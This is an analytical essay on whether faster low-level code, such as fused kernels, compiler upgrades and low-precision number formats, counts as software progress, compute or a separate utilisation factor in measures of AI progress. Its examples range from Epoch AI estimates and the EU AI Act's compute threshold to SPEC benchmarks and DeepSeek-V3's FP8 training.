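In a 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho defines software progress as a reduction, through better algorithms or data, in the training compute needed to reach the same capability. Training compute here means the number of operations, so cleaner training text counts as software progress but a rewritten kernel doesn't, even though it is software.

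The kernel can still raise effective compute if the team uses the saved time to perform more operations, but the increase then counts toward the compute factor, not software progress.

Researchers estimate software progress from each model's training compute, its release date and some measure of its capability. They can pick a level of capability and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls, or fit a statistical model to all the data at once. The estimates Ho collected range from 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho's own best guess is about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×.

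These estimates hold the number of training operations equal, as one of Ho's examples shows. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as many operations to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. From comparisons like this, Ho gets a rate of 2 to 5 times a year. Chips and kernels also improved in those five years, but the rate includes none of that improvement.

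*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho co-wrote, addresses a weakness in the capability measure. Models soon reach the top of most benchmarks, so few tests remain useful long enough to compare old models with new ones. The paper puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. The training compute needed to reach a fixed level on that scale falls about sixfold a year. A faster kernel doesn't change a model's position on the scale, which depends only on test performance, or the number of operations the model requires.

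In practice, some kernel gains probably get into these estimates, because outsiders often have to estimate training compute from chip-time. If their guess at utilisation is outdated, a faster kernel looks like a better algorithm, as in the earlier example.

### Two measures in dollars

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, openly includes kernels among the innovations he calls "compute multipliers". An innovation with a multiplier of two lets a developer get a result for $5 million that used to cost $10 million. It might be a change to the model's design or just a more efficient way to run the model on its hardware, and Amodei adds that new generations of chips have the same effect. By this measure, the kernel in the opening case has a multiplier of 1.5.

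Amodei guesses that the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year. In his essay, he contrasts this with 1.68 times a year from a 2020 paper by his team, which is Hernandez and Brown's doubling every 16 months expressed as an annual rate. He thinks progress has sped up since then, but notes that the older figure leaves out efficiency and hardware.

The gap between 1.68 and 4 is therefore partly a matter of definition. Chips whose price-performance doubles every two years improve 1.41-fold a year, and 1.68 × 1.41 is about 2.4. If the fourfold figure includes hardware, as the wording suggests, hardware would explain more than a third of the gap on a log scale, even if algorithmic progress had not accelerated. Better kernels would explain some of the rest.

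*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, also uses dollars, but measures the cost of using models instead of training them. For leading models, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Competition, better hardware and better algorithms all contributed. To reduce the effect of competition, the team looked only at open models, whose weights anyone can download. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year that they call progress in algorithmic efficiency.

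That threefold figure would include gains from faster kernels. Suppose a company that hosts an open model rewrites a kernel, doubling the text it can generate per chip-hour, and halves its price. Chip prices haven't changed, so dividing by hardware prices leaves the full reduction to be counted as algorithmic progress. The same would happen if the company raised its chips' utilisation by processing more customers' requests at once. Only a hardware price based on the operations that chips deliver in practice would exclude such gains.

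The sixfold figure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and the threefold figure in *The Price of Progress* are both called algorithmic efficiency, but only the threefold figure includes kernels. The sixfold figure measures operations in training and the threefold figure measures the price of use, so there is no reason for them to match, and the gap between them doesn't show that kernels slow progress.

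### What Anthropic publishes

AI companies have recently begun to release their own measurements. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the trend in the company's pretraining loss and proposed that laboratories use loss, with other measurements, to set common limits. A laboratory would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The following month Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with that company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which assesses loss as a basis for such limits.

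Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. It doesn't count operations, chip-hours or dollars, and training the same model with a faster kernel gives the same loss, apart from rounding. The loss falls only if the laboratory spends the saved time on a bigger model or more data. This makes loss convenient for setting a limit, because a laboratory has to stop at the same point whether it got there with better kernels or more chips. But loss alone doesn't show what caused the progress. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. Better kernels may have contributed, along with bigger budgets, newer chips and better methods.

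Loss also doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. Radar Digital gives the example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A kernel that let Anthropic do more reinforcement learning in the same time could raise a model's score on the index without affecting its loss.

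Kaplan also says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and credits algorithmic progress. Anthropic staff clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

Faster kernels can't directly explain the low count, since they shorten the time 10²⁶ operations take but don't reduce the number of operations. The savings must have come from the models' design, the training methods or the data. Kernels may have helped indirectly by making some designs practical, as FlashAttention did for longer texts. On this evidence, Kaplan's algorithmic progress is the narrow kind that excludes low-level gains, whereas Amodei, at the same company, includes them in his compute multipliers.

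Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Analysts can overestimate it by assuming that chips run at a higher utilisation than they do. Such an error would also distort estimates of software progress. If analysts think a model took 10²⁶ operations when it took half as many, they will underrate the efficiency of its methods by a factor of two.

The company's earlier measurements, from September 2026, are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute, with the compute results given as percentages. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that about 6% of research and development compute went to safety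 work and about 12% to research driven by AI in the week of 13–20 July.

If a kernel speeds up all work equally, these shares stay the same in any unit. If it speeds up only some of the work, how the shares change depends on the unit. Suppose that a fixed amount of safety work takes 6 of every 100 chip-hours, that all chips run at the same utilisation, and that a new kernel doubles the speed of everything except safety work. The work that took the other 94 chip-hours now takes 47. If the company does no extra work, the safety share rises to 11% of chip-hours but stays at 6% of operations. If the company fills the free time with more of the other work, the safety share stays at 6% of chip-hours but falls to about 3% of operations.

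### How European law counts training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing that risk. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models allow two main methods for estimating the number of operations.

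The hardware-based method multiplies chip-time by peak throughput and utilisation, as outsiders do when a developer publishes no count. The architecture-based method uses the model and its data. For the transformer designs behind most language models, it comes to approximately:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six consists of two operations per parameter for each token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

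Suppose the model in the opening case has 16 billion parameters and the team trains it on 8 trillion tokens. The two methods then agree on 7.7 × 10²³ operations. With the new kernel, the team can either train the same model in 20 days or carry on for 30 days and use 12 trillion tokens:

| Method | Old kernel, 30 days | New kernel, 20 days, same data | New kernel, 30 days, more data |
|---|---|---|---|
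| Chip-time, with correct utilisation | 7.7 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²³ | 1.15 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-time, with utilisation left at 30% | 7.7 × 10²³ | 5.1 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²³ |
| Model size and data | 7.7 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²³ | 1.15 × 10²⁴ |

The faster kernel doesn't change the chip-time estimate for the same model as long as the developer updates the utilisation. If the developer keeps the old utilisation of 30%, the estimate is a third too low. The guidelines call for estimates accurate to within 30%, so this error would be too large.

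A faster kernel can also move a developer across the threshold. With ten times as many chips, the old kernel performs 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days, which is below the threshold of 10²⁵. The new kernel performs 1.15 × 10²⁵ in the same time, on the same chips and at the same cost, so the model is now presumed to have systemic risk.

The hardware-based estimate also depends on which kind of utilisation is used. In the earlier example of a team that stops repeating the forward pass, an estimate based on HFU falls by a quarter, though the model is the same, while one based on MFU doesn't change. A developer who trains in FP8 also has to use the FP8 peak, with a utilisation measured against that peak. The Act's threshold counts an FP8 operation the same as a BF16 one, unlike the US export-control metric for chips, which takes the number of bits into account.

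Kernels matter more for any rule that enforces a limit on operations by monitoring chips. backslashN worries that Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ is bad for proposed international agreements of this sort, which assume that dangerous models need clusters big enough to monitor. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 43,000 H100s at 30% utilisation, but only about 29,000 at 45%. An inspector who counted chips and assumed 30% would overlook a cluster that was large enough at 45%.

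### The measures side by side

The last column of this table gives the effect of a faster kernel that leaves the model's design and its number format unchanged.

| Measure | Unit | What it holds fixed | Headline result | Where a faster kernel lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training operations | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 44 times fewer, 2012–2019 | Nowhere |
| DAWNBench | Dollars per training run | Roughly ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet | 184 times cheaper | In the total, mixed with other causes |
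| Pilz and colleagues | Dollars, converted to operations | Performance or investment | A framework, with no single rate | Hardware if operations means performed, algorithms if it means peak |
| Epoch AI (Ho's definition) | Training operations | Capability | About 10 times a year | Compute, if the developer performs more operations |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training operations | Level on a common scale of capability | About 6 times a year | Compute, as above |
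| Amodei's compute multipliers | Dollars | Capability | About 4 times a year | In the multiplier |
| *The Price of Progress* | Dollars to run a benchmark | Benchmark score | About 3 times a year after hardware prices | Algorithmic efficiency |
| Kaplan, pretraining loss | Prediction error | No resource | Loss falls over time | Only in a bigger or longer run |
| Kaplan, training compute | Training operations | Nothing | Most 2026 Claude models below 10²⁶ | Nowhere, for the same model |
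| Anthropic, compute allocation | Share of research compute | Total of 100% | Safety about 6%, AI-driven research about 12% | Depends on the unit behind the share and on which work speeds up |
| EU, hardware-based | Training operations, from chip-time | Nothing | Threshold of 10²⁵ | Cancels out if utilisation is correct |
| EU, architecture-based | Training operations, from model and data | Nothing | Threshold of 10²⁵ | Nowhere, for the same model and data |

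## What are the arguments for calling them software, hardware or neither?

How a faster kernel is counted usually depends on the measure's unit, but someone has to choose that unit, and people disagree about what kind of gain this is. It could be software progress, like a better training method, or equivalent to more compute, as if the team had bought more chips, or it could belong in its own category. All three views fit the opening case, where a rewritten kernel cut a training run from 30 days to 20. The arguments are therefore mostly about what happens to the gain when circumstances change, for example when the team switches to different chips or a different model.

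### The case for software

Faster kernels can be called software progress because engineers produce the gain by writing code, and it works on chips the team already owns. A laboratory that wants 50% more chips has to pay for each one, but a published kernel costs almost nothing to copy, whether to 1,000 chips or 100,000, and competitors can use it too. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei describes the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, as mostly about engineering efficiency, and he expects American and Chinese laboratories to apply them soon. His essay argues for restricting chip exports to China. Such restrictions can block shipments of chips, but they can't prevent anyone from downloading a published kernel.

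Economists call progress that arrives in new machines "embodied" technical change, and progress that gets more out of existing machines "disembodied". This distinction also seems to put kernels with software. In *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957), Robert Solow measured technical progress as the growth in output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. This treats an improvement as if it reached every machine at once, old or new. Solow objected to that assumption in *Investment and Technical Progress* (1960), because many innovations are no use until firms buy new equipment that contains them.

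Suppose a company owns 1,000 chips that each do one unit of work a day. If it replaces 200 of them with chips that are twice as fast, its output rises to 1,200 units. It has to replace the other 800 to get the full benefit, so this progress is embodied in the chips. If an engineer instead writes a kernel that makes all the original chips 1.5 times as fast, output rises to 1,500 units as soon as the company installs it. Because the company needs no new chips, this progress is disembodied, like a better training method.

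The analogy is weaker for a kernel that runs only on some chips. If the new kernel needs a feature that only the 200 newest chips have, output rises to 1,100 units, and the company has to buy more new chips to gain any more. The distinction also separates kernels from chips without showing how to divide up disembodied progress, so it is not a reason to put kernels and training methods in the same category.

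A well-known precedent for doing so is Robert Bixby's comparison, reported by Hernandez and Brown, of 21 years of commercial optimisation software run on the same hardware. The programs solved 1,892 mixed-integer problems, which involve finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send. Speed doubled about every 13 months, which multiplied it by roughly 680,000 over the 21 years, compared with about 1,500 from Moore's law.

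Hernandez and Brown present this as algorithmic progress, but Bixby measured seconds, not operations. Much of the gain presumably came from better mathematics, but a release that used the same mathematics and only made better use of the computer's memory would also have counted. It would not have counted under Hernandez and Brown's own AlexNet measure. They also cite a 2013 review by Katja Grace that had a similar effect for chess and Go, because it attributed to software every improvement in playing strength that faster hardware didn't explain.

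Bixby was the chief executive of Gurobi, which sold one of the solvers, so he had a reason to show large gains. He stopped any attempt that reached 30,000 seconds and recorded that as its time, which makes the oldest solvers look faster than they were and understates the overall gain. Running old programs on a newer computer may overstate it, since their programmers had tuned them for different machines.

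The main problem with the software label is that it covers two different kinds of gain. A better training method gets more capability from each operation on almost any chip. A faster kernel runs the same operations in less time, and if it was written for one chip, it can lose much of its value when the team buys another. A reader told that software progress was tenfold would not know which kind of gain was meant.

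A defender of the label can answer that training methods and model designs depend on chips too. Hernandez and Brown quote the designers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, who looked for a way to leave out many of the network's connections while still using dense matrices, because existing hardware handled those well. If a design chosen to suit the hardware counts as an algorithm, it is hard to exclude a kernel just because it suits the hardware. This is a fair answer on chip dependence, but it doesn't address the number of operations.

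### The case for hardware, or for more compute

After the engineer in the opening case rewrote the kernel, each chip performed 50% more operations per day, but training the model still took 7.7 × 10²³ operations. Nobody had learned anything new about how to train a model. Renting 500 more H100s and keeping the old kernel would have shortened the run by the same amount, if the larger cluster had run as efficiently.

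In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes imagines that Anthropic is training at 60% utilisation and buys more chips. The connections between chips become a bottleneck, and utilisation falls to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60% through brilliant work on the low-level code. Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei would call this a compute multiplier of 1.5. He accepts that the work is real, but would strongly prefer to count it as more compute, since the company has more chips and utilisation has only returned to its earlier level.

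In his example, suppose the company goes from 1,000 chips to 2,000, each with a peak of one unit. Its useful work rises from 600 units to 800 with the new chips, then to 1,200 after the engineers' repair. Anyone tracking operations will already see that compute has doubled, so multiplying by a further 1.5 for the repair would count the same gain twice.

Byrnes thinks a lot of low-level work is like this, because teams have to keep rewriting code to hold utilisation steady as chips get faster and clusters grow. An outsider would see a company training at about the same utilisation as the year before, on more and faster chips, and would credit the whole increase to compute. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, so his view of how common this is carries less weight than his argument about how to classify it. But the pattern is old. Jack Dongarra, who co-wrote the LINPACK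 library for solving systems of equations, won the 2021 Turing Award for work that let scientific software "keep pace with exponential hardware improvements", according to the citation quoted by Software Engineering Daily (2025).

Some speed-ups only undo a mistake. On a podcast from MIT CSAIL Alliances, the computer scientist Charles Leiserson recalls a company whose new recruit added a feature to a system and made the whole system ten times slower. Fixing the mistake would make the system ten times faster, but it would be odd to call that tenfold progress in software.

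Economists have long dealt with a similar problem, because factories don't always use all their machines. "What belongs in a production function is capital in use, not capital in place," Solow wrote in 1957. He had no yearly figures for idle machines, so he assumed that the idle share matched the unemployment rate. Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches's *The Explanation of Productivity Change* (1967) instead estimated how heavily factories used their equipment from the electricity its motors consumed. After this and several other corrections, growth in inputs explained 96.7% of the growth in American private output between 1945 and 1965, up from 52.4%. Much of what had looked like technical progress was now counted as growth in labour and capital. By the same reasoning, higher utilisation of chips counts as more compute.

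The analogy fits Byrnes's example fairly well but the opening case less well. Economists were mainly correcting for machines that stood idle because a factory was closed for the night or had too few orders. Adding a second shift requires more workers and customers, but no invention. The team's 1,000 GPUs run day and night with either kernel, so if economists measured their use in hours, they would find no change in utilisation and would record the new kernel as a productivity gain. If they measured electricity instead, they might count part of the gain as higher utilisation, since arithmetic circuits draw more power when they are busy. The analogy is therefore best for work that restores an earlier level of utilisation, and weaker for something like FlashAttention, which ran faster than the old code ever had on the same chip.

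The computer industry has counted compilers as part of a machine's performance for decades. The best-known test of processors comes from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation whose members include chip makers, software companies and universities. The latest version, SPEC CPU 2026, has 52 programs that test a system's processor, memory and compilers (SPEC, 2026). SPEC supplies the source code and the tester compiles it. A system's speed score on each program is the reference machine's time divided by its own. For example, a program that plays the board game Othello took 37,556 seconds on the reference machine and 2,956 on another system, so that system scored 12.7.

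People use SPEC's benchmark scores to compare processors, but SPEC says it designed them to depend on the memory and compiler too. A better compiler gives the same processor a higher score. ServeTheHome, a website about server hardware, notes that scores on a given machine typically rise as a SPEC suite gets older, especially soon after its release.

SPEC doesn't accept every compiler gain, however. Its run rules forbid "benchmark specials", optimisations so narrow that they help the test and little else. One way to show that an optimisation isn't a benchmark special is to show that it speeds up part of an independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the optimisation and ten without. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that SPEC effectively withdrew more than 2,600 results for the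 previous suite because Intel's compiler contained an optimisation aimed at a single test. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* reproduces the ruling, in which SPEC objected that the compiler relied on prior knowledge of the test. This standard could allow a general compiler upgrade to count as part of the machine, but would exclude a kernel that helps only one company's model.

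One objection to the hardware label is that the gain doesn't come with the hardware. Two laboratories with identical chips can reach 20% and 40% utilisation because one has better code, and calling the gain hardware progress hides that difference in code.

Utilisation also depends partly on the model's design. Byrnes gives the example of long texts, for which the memory demands of the original form of attention would have pushed utilisation close to zero. In 2019 researchers found a version that shares keys and values between attention heads. It made longer texts practical but performed somewhat worse, and later designs recovered most of the lost performance. These designs came from machine-learning research, but they help partly because the chip spends less time waiting for memory.

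Those who count faster low-level code as hardware progress can avoid most of the difficulty by saying "compute" instead of "hardware". Compute here means the total number of operations performed, whatever made it grow. The term is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish between a bigger budget, better chips and better code.

### The case for a separate category

Gains from faster kernels can be counted as neither hardware nor software progress, because the chain from dollars to capability already has a separate factor for utilisation, between the chip's peak speed and the capability gained per operation. Counting the gains there avoids giving them a label that only partly fits. In the roofline model of Williams and colleagues, a kernel's speed limit depends on the chip's peak speed and bandwidth and on the program's operations per byte. For a memory-bound kernel, doubling either the bandwidth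 or the operations per byte can double the limit, so it makes little sense to ask which of them the speed comes from. Utilisation also has its own ceiling of 100%, which is another reason to treat it separately.

The effect of faster low-level code is fairly easy to measure separately, at least for the team that owns the chips, which can train the same model on the same chips with the old code and then the new, and compare the times. Economists have a much harder job. In *The Embodiment Hypothesis* (1966), Jorgenson showed that figures for output, labour and investment can't separate embodied from disembodied progress without independent evidence of how much better the new machines are. For AI chips, this evidence is the peak speed on the datasheet. The number of operations follows from the model's design, so the team can use the training time to calculate utilisation, the share of peak speed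 the chips achieve.

Supercomputing has worked this way since the 1990s. The TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers that Dongarra helped to start, ranks machines by how fast they solve a very large system of equations in a benchmark that grew out of LINPACK. It publishes each machine's achieved speed and theoretical peak. The rules fix the number of operations at about ⅔ × n³ for n equations and exclude methods that need fewer, so a machine's score can rise through better-tuned code but not through a more efficient algorithm.

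The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee is an example of the difference. In June 2022 it achieved 1,102 quadrillion operations per second out of a peak of 1,686, or 65%. A year later it achieved 1,194 out of 1,680, or 71%. Achieved speed rose 8% while the peak fell slightly, so the gain must have come from running the machine better. LINPACK figures don't carry over to AI training, because the benchmark consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which suits these chips unusually well. But the TOP500 has kept peak, achieved speed and algorithm separate for three decades without much trouble.

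Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) make a similar separation in *There's plenty of room at the Top*. They name software, algorithms and hardware architecture as the three sources of faster computing as transistors stop shrinking. Software here mainly means tuning a program to suit the machine. Their example is multiplying two matrices, each with 4,096 rows and columns. Moving from Python to the faster language C made the program 47 times as fast, and further tuning for the processor brought the total speedup to 62,806 times. Intel (2020) reproduced the results in a conference talk.

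*Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Leiserson, 2018) is a lecture version of the same example that lists the time for each step, and later course slides (FastCode, 2024) have the full series. The computer had 18 processor cores and could do at most 836 billion operations per second.

| Version | Time | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 s | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 s | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 s | 0.014% |
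| The same loops in a different order | 178 s | 0.09% |
| Compiler's optimisations switched on | 55 s | 0.3% |
| All 18 cores | 3.04 s | 5.4% |
| Work divided into ever smaller blocks | 1.30 s | 12.6% |
| Compiler uses vector instructions | 0.70 s | 23.5% |
| Programmer chooses the vector instructions | 0.39 s | 41.7% |

Every version of the program does the same 137 billion additions and multiplications. Reordering the loops made it 6.5 times as fast because the program then read memory in sequence, and the share of requests that missed the processor's caches fell from 7.7% to 1.0%. The last version ran more than 53,000 times as fast as the first. Neither a count of operations nor peak operations per dollar would show any of this progress.

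The size of that gain depends heavily on the starting point. Large models aren't trained with loops in plain Python, and a team that started with code that already used the compiler's vector instructions would have gained a factor of only 1.8. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* predicts that such gains will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and will show diminishing returns. That is a reason to track them separately, since adding them to a smoother trend in algorithms or chips would make both harder to interpret.

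A separate category also has drawbacks. Laboratories often don't publish their utilisation, so outsiders would have to guess it. Even with full access, the code can be hard to separate from the chip. Tom's Hardware reports that SPEC considered two AI programs for its new suite, llama.cpp and whisper.cpp, which run language and speech models. To make them portable, SPEC had to remove processor-specific instructions. The programs then behaved so differently from the versions people use that SPEC left them out.

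Byrnes's Red Queen effect also makes this work hard to measure. If a company's utilisation stays at 40% for five years as its chips change, a chart of utilisation is flat, and the engineers who kept it there seem to have achieved nothing. Measuring their contribution requires running the old code on the new chips and comparing its utilisation with the 40%. Only a laboratory with both generations of code can do this, and few have reason to publish the result.

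### Five questions

Five questions help show where the three views differ. The table applies them to a fused kernel, a compiler upgrade and a communication schedule (the code that sets when chips exchange data during training). It also includes a new chip, which everyone agrees is hardware, and a better training method, which everyone agrees is software.

| Question | Fused kernel | Compiler upgrade | Communication schedule | New chip | Better training method |
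|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it code? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it need a new chip? | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Does the gain survive a change of chip? | In part, often only after a rewrite | Usually, but its size varies | In part, depending on the links between chips | Does not apply | Mostly |
| Does it survive a change of model? | Only if the new model has the same steps | Usually | In part, depending on the size of the layers | Usually | Often |
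| Does it alter the number of operations the model requires? | No | No | No | No | Yes |

All three optimisations, like the training method, are code and don't need a new chip, which is why the software label seems natural. The classification is less clear when an optimisation relies on a feature that only new chips have, such as a coarser number format.

**Does the gain carry over to a new chip?** Lecturers at MIT CSAIL reran the hand-tuned matrix code on a newer Intel machine with 5.5 times the peak throughput. The program ran only about 3.3 times as fast, taking about 0.12 seconds instead of 0.39, and its share of the peak dropped from 42% to roughly 25%. The code had slightly beaten Intel's own library on the old machine, but the library was about twice as fast as the code on the new one. Code with instructions hand-chosen for the new processor took 0.052 seconds and reached 58% of the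 peak.

A flat chart of utilisation leaves out this comparison. The old code kept much of its value, but rewriting it made the program more than twice as fast again. Someone who looked only at the best code on each machine would have seen a rise from 42% to 58% and called it a gain of 1.4 times.

A compiler upgrade depends less on one chip, because developers can update the compiler for many processors and users only have to recompile their programs. But the benefit can differ a lot between machines. Letting the compiler use vector instructions made the matrix program 1.87 times as fast on the older computer and 1.24 to 1.32 times as fast on the newer one, depending on which instructions the compiler used.

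The benefit of a communication schedule depends mostly on how fast the chips are relative to the links. In the earlier example, perfectly overlapping six milliseconds of arithmetic with four of data transfer cut the total from ten milliseconds to six. If the team then buys chips that do the arithmetic in three milliseconds but keeps the same links, each step takes four milliseconds with overlap and seven without. The schedule still helps, but the arithmetic circuits are idle for a quarter of every step, and the team can recover that time only by sending less data or buying faster links.

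**Does the speedup carry over to other models?** Fused kernels carry over least well. FlashAttention, for example, had to be rewritten for each new variant of attention. Compiler upgrades carry over more easily. Byrnes mentions the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where in 2024 someone cut the time by about 9% just by installing a newer version of PyTorch that nobody had designed for that particular model. Compiler gains are still far from universal, since torch.compile slowed down some language models.

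A communication schedule falls between the two. A model with smaller layers may do less arithmetic for every byte it sends, leaving the chips less computation to do while data is being sent. How well the schedule works also depends on the number of chips. In Byrnes's example, the company kept its model and chip type but ran into trouble when it added chips.

**Does it alter the number of operations?** This is the best question for the compute view, provided "operations" means those the model requires, not those the hardware performs. None of the three optimisations changes the number required, but the better training method does. The number performed can still change. FlashAttention performs more operations than the standard code, while compiled code may perform fewer, because a compiler can drop any calculation that doesn't affect the output. SPEC warns benchmark designers about this, since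 a program that repeats a loop a billion times and never prints the result may finish almost instantly.

The three optimisations resemble a training method in how people make and distribute them, and a chip in how they affect the arithmetic. Which resemblance matters more depends on the purpose. An official who wants to know whether a country could catch up without importing chips should count the gain as software, because it comes from code and needs no new hardware. Someone checking how many operations went into a model should count it as compute.

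The two questions about survival matter most for projecting a trend. A better training method that survives a change of chip and model can add to all later gains. A kernel that has to be rewritten for every new chip may add nothing to the trend, even if it saves millions of dollars in the year it is written. A compiler upgrade is more like the training method than a hand-written kernel is. Counting all low-level optimisation as software would therefore overstate how much of it lasts, and counting it all as hardware would hide the part that does. A separate figure for utilisation, with the old code timed on the new chips wherever possible, shows both the lasting and the temporary gains.

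## What happens when the chip and the code change together?

Most of the comparisons so far changed either the chip or the code and held the other fixed. Some of the largest speed-ups in AI require changing both, because the new chip has circuits that old code doesn't use, and the new code doesn't work without them. How much of such a gain is credited to hardware and how much to software depends on which change an analyst counts first.

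Suppose a training run takes 30 days on old chips with old code. The old code on new chips takes 25 days, 1.2 times as fast. New code on the old chips still takes 30 days, because its speedup relies on a circuit they lack. The new code on the new chips takes 15 days, twice as fast as the original run.

| Order of counting | Days | Credit to the chip | Credit to the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip first, then code | 30 → 25 → 15 | 1.2× | 1.67× |
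| Code first, then chip | 30 → 30 → 15 | 2× | 1× |

Both rows multiply to 2, and both use correct timings. The chip gets credit for five of the 15 days saved if it is counted first, and for all 15 if the code is counted first. One compromise, the Shapley value from game theory, averages over the two orders. Because speed-ups multiply, the right average is the geometric mean, which credits the chip with √(1.2 × 2), or 1.55, and the code with √(1.67 × 1), or 1.29. But this weights both orders equally, even though engineers seldom finish tuning code for a chip before they have the chip. Reporting three numbers is more informative: 1.2 for the chip alone, 1 for the code alone, and 1.67 for the extra gain from combining them.

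### Why shorter numbers are faster

Number formats are the clearest case of a joint gain. A circuit that multiplies two numbers combines each digit of one with each digit of the other, as in long multiplication, so halving the digits cuts the circuit to roughly a quarter of its size. Shorter numbers also use less memory and bandwidth. In practice, chip designers have usually doubled peak throughput each time they halved the bits, as NVIDIA did between BF16 and FP8 on the H100.

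The chip needs circuits that multiply numbers in the short format and add up the products in a longer one, because small errors build up over thousands of additions. The kernels and the training method have to fit the model's numbers into a very small range. The four-bit format on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, has only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Kernels therefore divide each group of numbers by a shared scale factor, chosen so that the largest becomes 6, then round the results and store the scale factor with them.

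Suppose a group contains 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 60. The scale factor is 10, so the three small numbers become 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, which all round to zero. If the 60 were in a different group, the scale factor would be 0.15, and the three numbers would become 0.225, 0.45 and 0.9 after rounding and rescaling. Smaller groups limit how many numbers an outlier affects, but they need more scale factors.

### DeepSeek-V3's training in FP8

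NVIDIA added FP8 circuits to its chips in 2022. Two years later, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) still reported relatively few successes with such formats in training large language models. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China with slower links between chips. Most of the model's arithmetic is in its linear layers, each of which needs three large matrix multiplications per training step. DeepSeek did all three in FP8, which in theory doubles their speed. It used BF16 or FP32 for more sensitive parts, including attention, and kept a full-precision master copy of the weights.

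The standard method used one scale factor for a whole matrix, which left it vulnerable to outliers. DeepSeek used one for every 128 activations (the intermediate numbers that pass between layers) and one for every 128-by-128 block of weights. The H800's Tensor Cores could not apply so many scale factors during a multiplication, so the kernels had to do it.

The Tensor Cores also kept only about 14 bits when they added up FP8 products. In a test on random matrices with 4,096 products in each sum, the largest relative error was nearly 2%. DeepSeek's kernels therefore moved the running total out of the Tensor Cores after every 128 products and added it to an FP32 total on the chip's general-purpose units, where they also applied the scale factors. To keep the Tensor Cores busy, one group of threads multiplied while another moved its totals.

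DeepSeek checked the method by training two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each. Their loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from training in BF16, a difference DeepSeek considers within the normal randomness of training. DeepSeek didn't run this comparison on V3 itself, so the evidence for the full-sized model is indirect.

*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) takes these custom kernels as confirmation that earlier FP8 methods were not economically viable, since DeepSeek would not have needed to write them otherwise. That goes a little too far, because a company might also write kernels to improve on a method that already worked. But the kernels do suggest that the peak FP8 speed on the datasheet was much less useful for training until someone had written the software.

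In its report, DeepSeek asks chip makers to build these functions into future hardware, and Blackwell chips have them. Their Tensor Cores read a scale factor for each block of 16 or 32 numbers and add up the results in FP32, according to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). NVIDIA had announced the scale factors before DeepSeek's report came out. Blackwell hardware therefore does a job that software did on the H800, a chip from the previous generation.

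### Training in FP4

Blackwell chips multiply FP4 numbers two or three times as fast as FP8 numbers, depending on the chip. NVIDIA tested whether four bits are enough for training by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in its own FP4 format, NVFP4, and comparing it with the same model trained in FP8. The FP4 model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the FP8 model scored 62.62%. The gap in loss was below 1% for most of the run and slightly above 1.5% near the end. On coding tests, the FP4 model averaged 56.7% and the FP8 model 59.5%, a difference NVIDIA suspects is due to noise in the tests.

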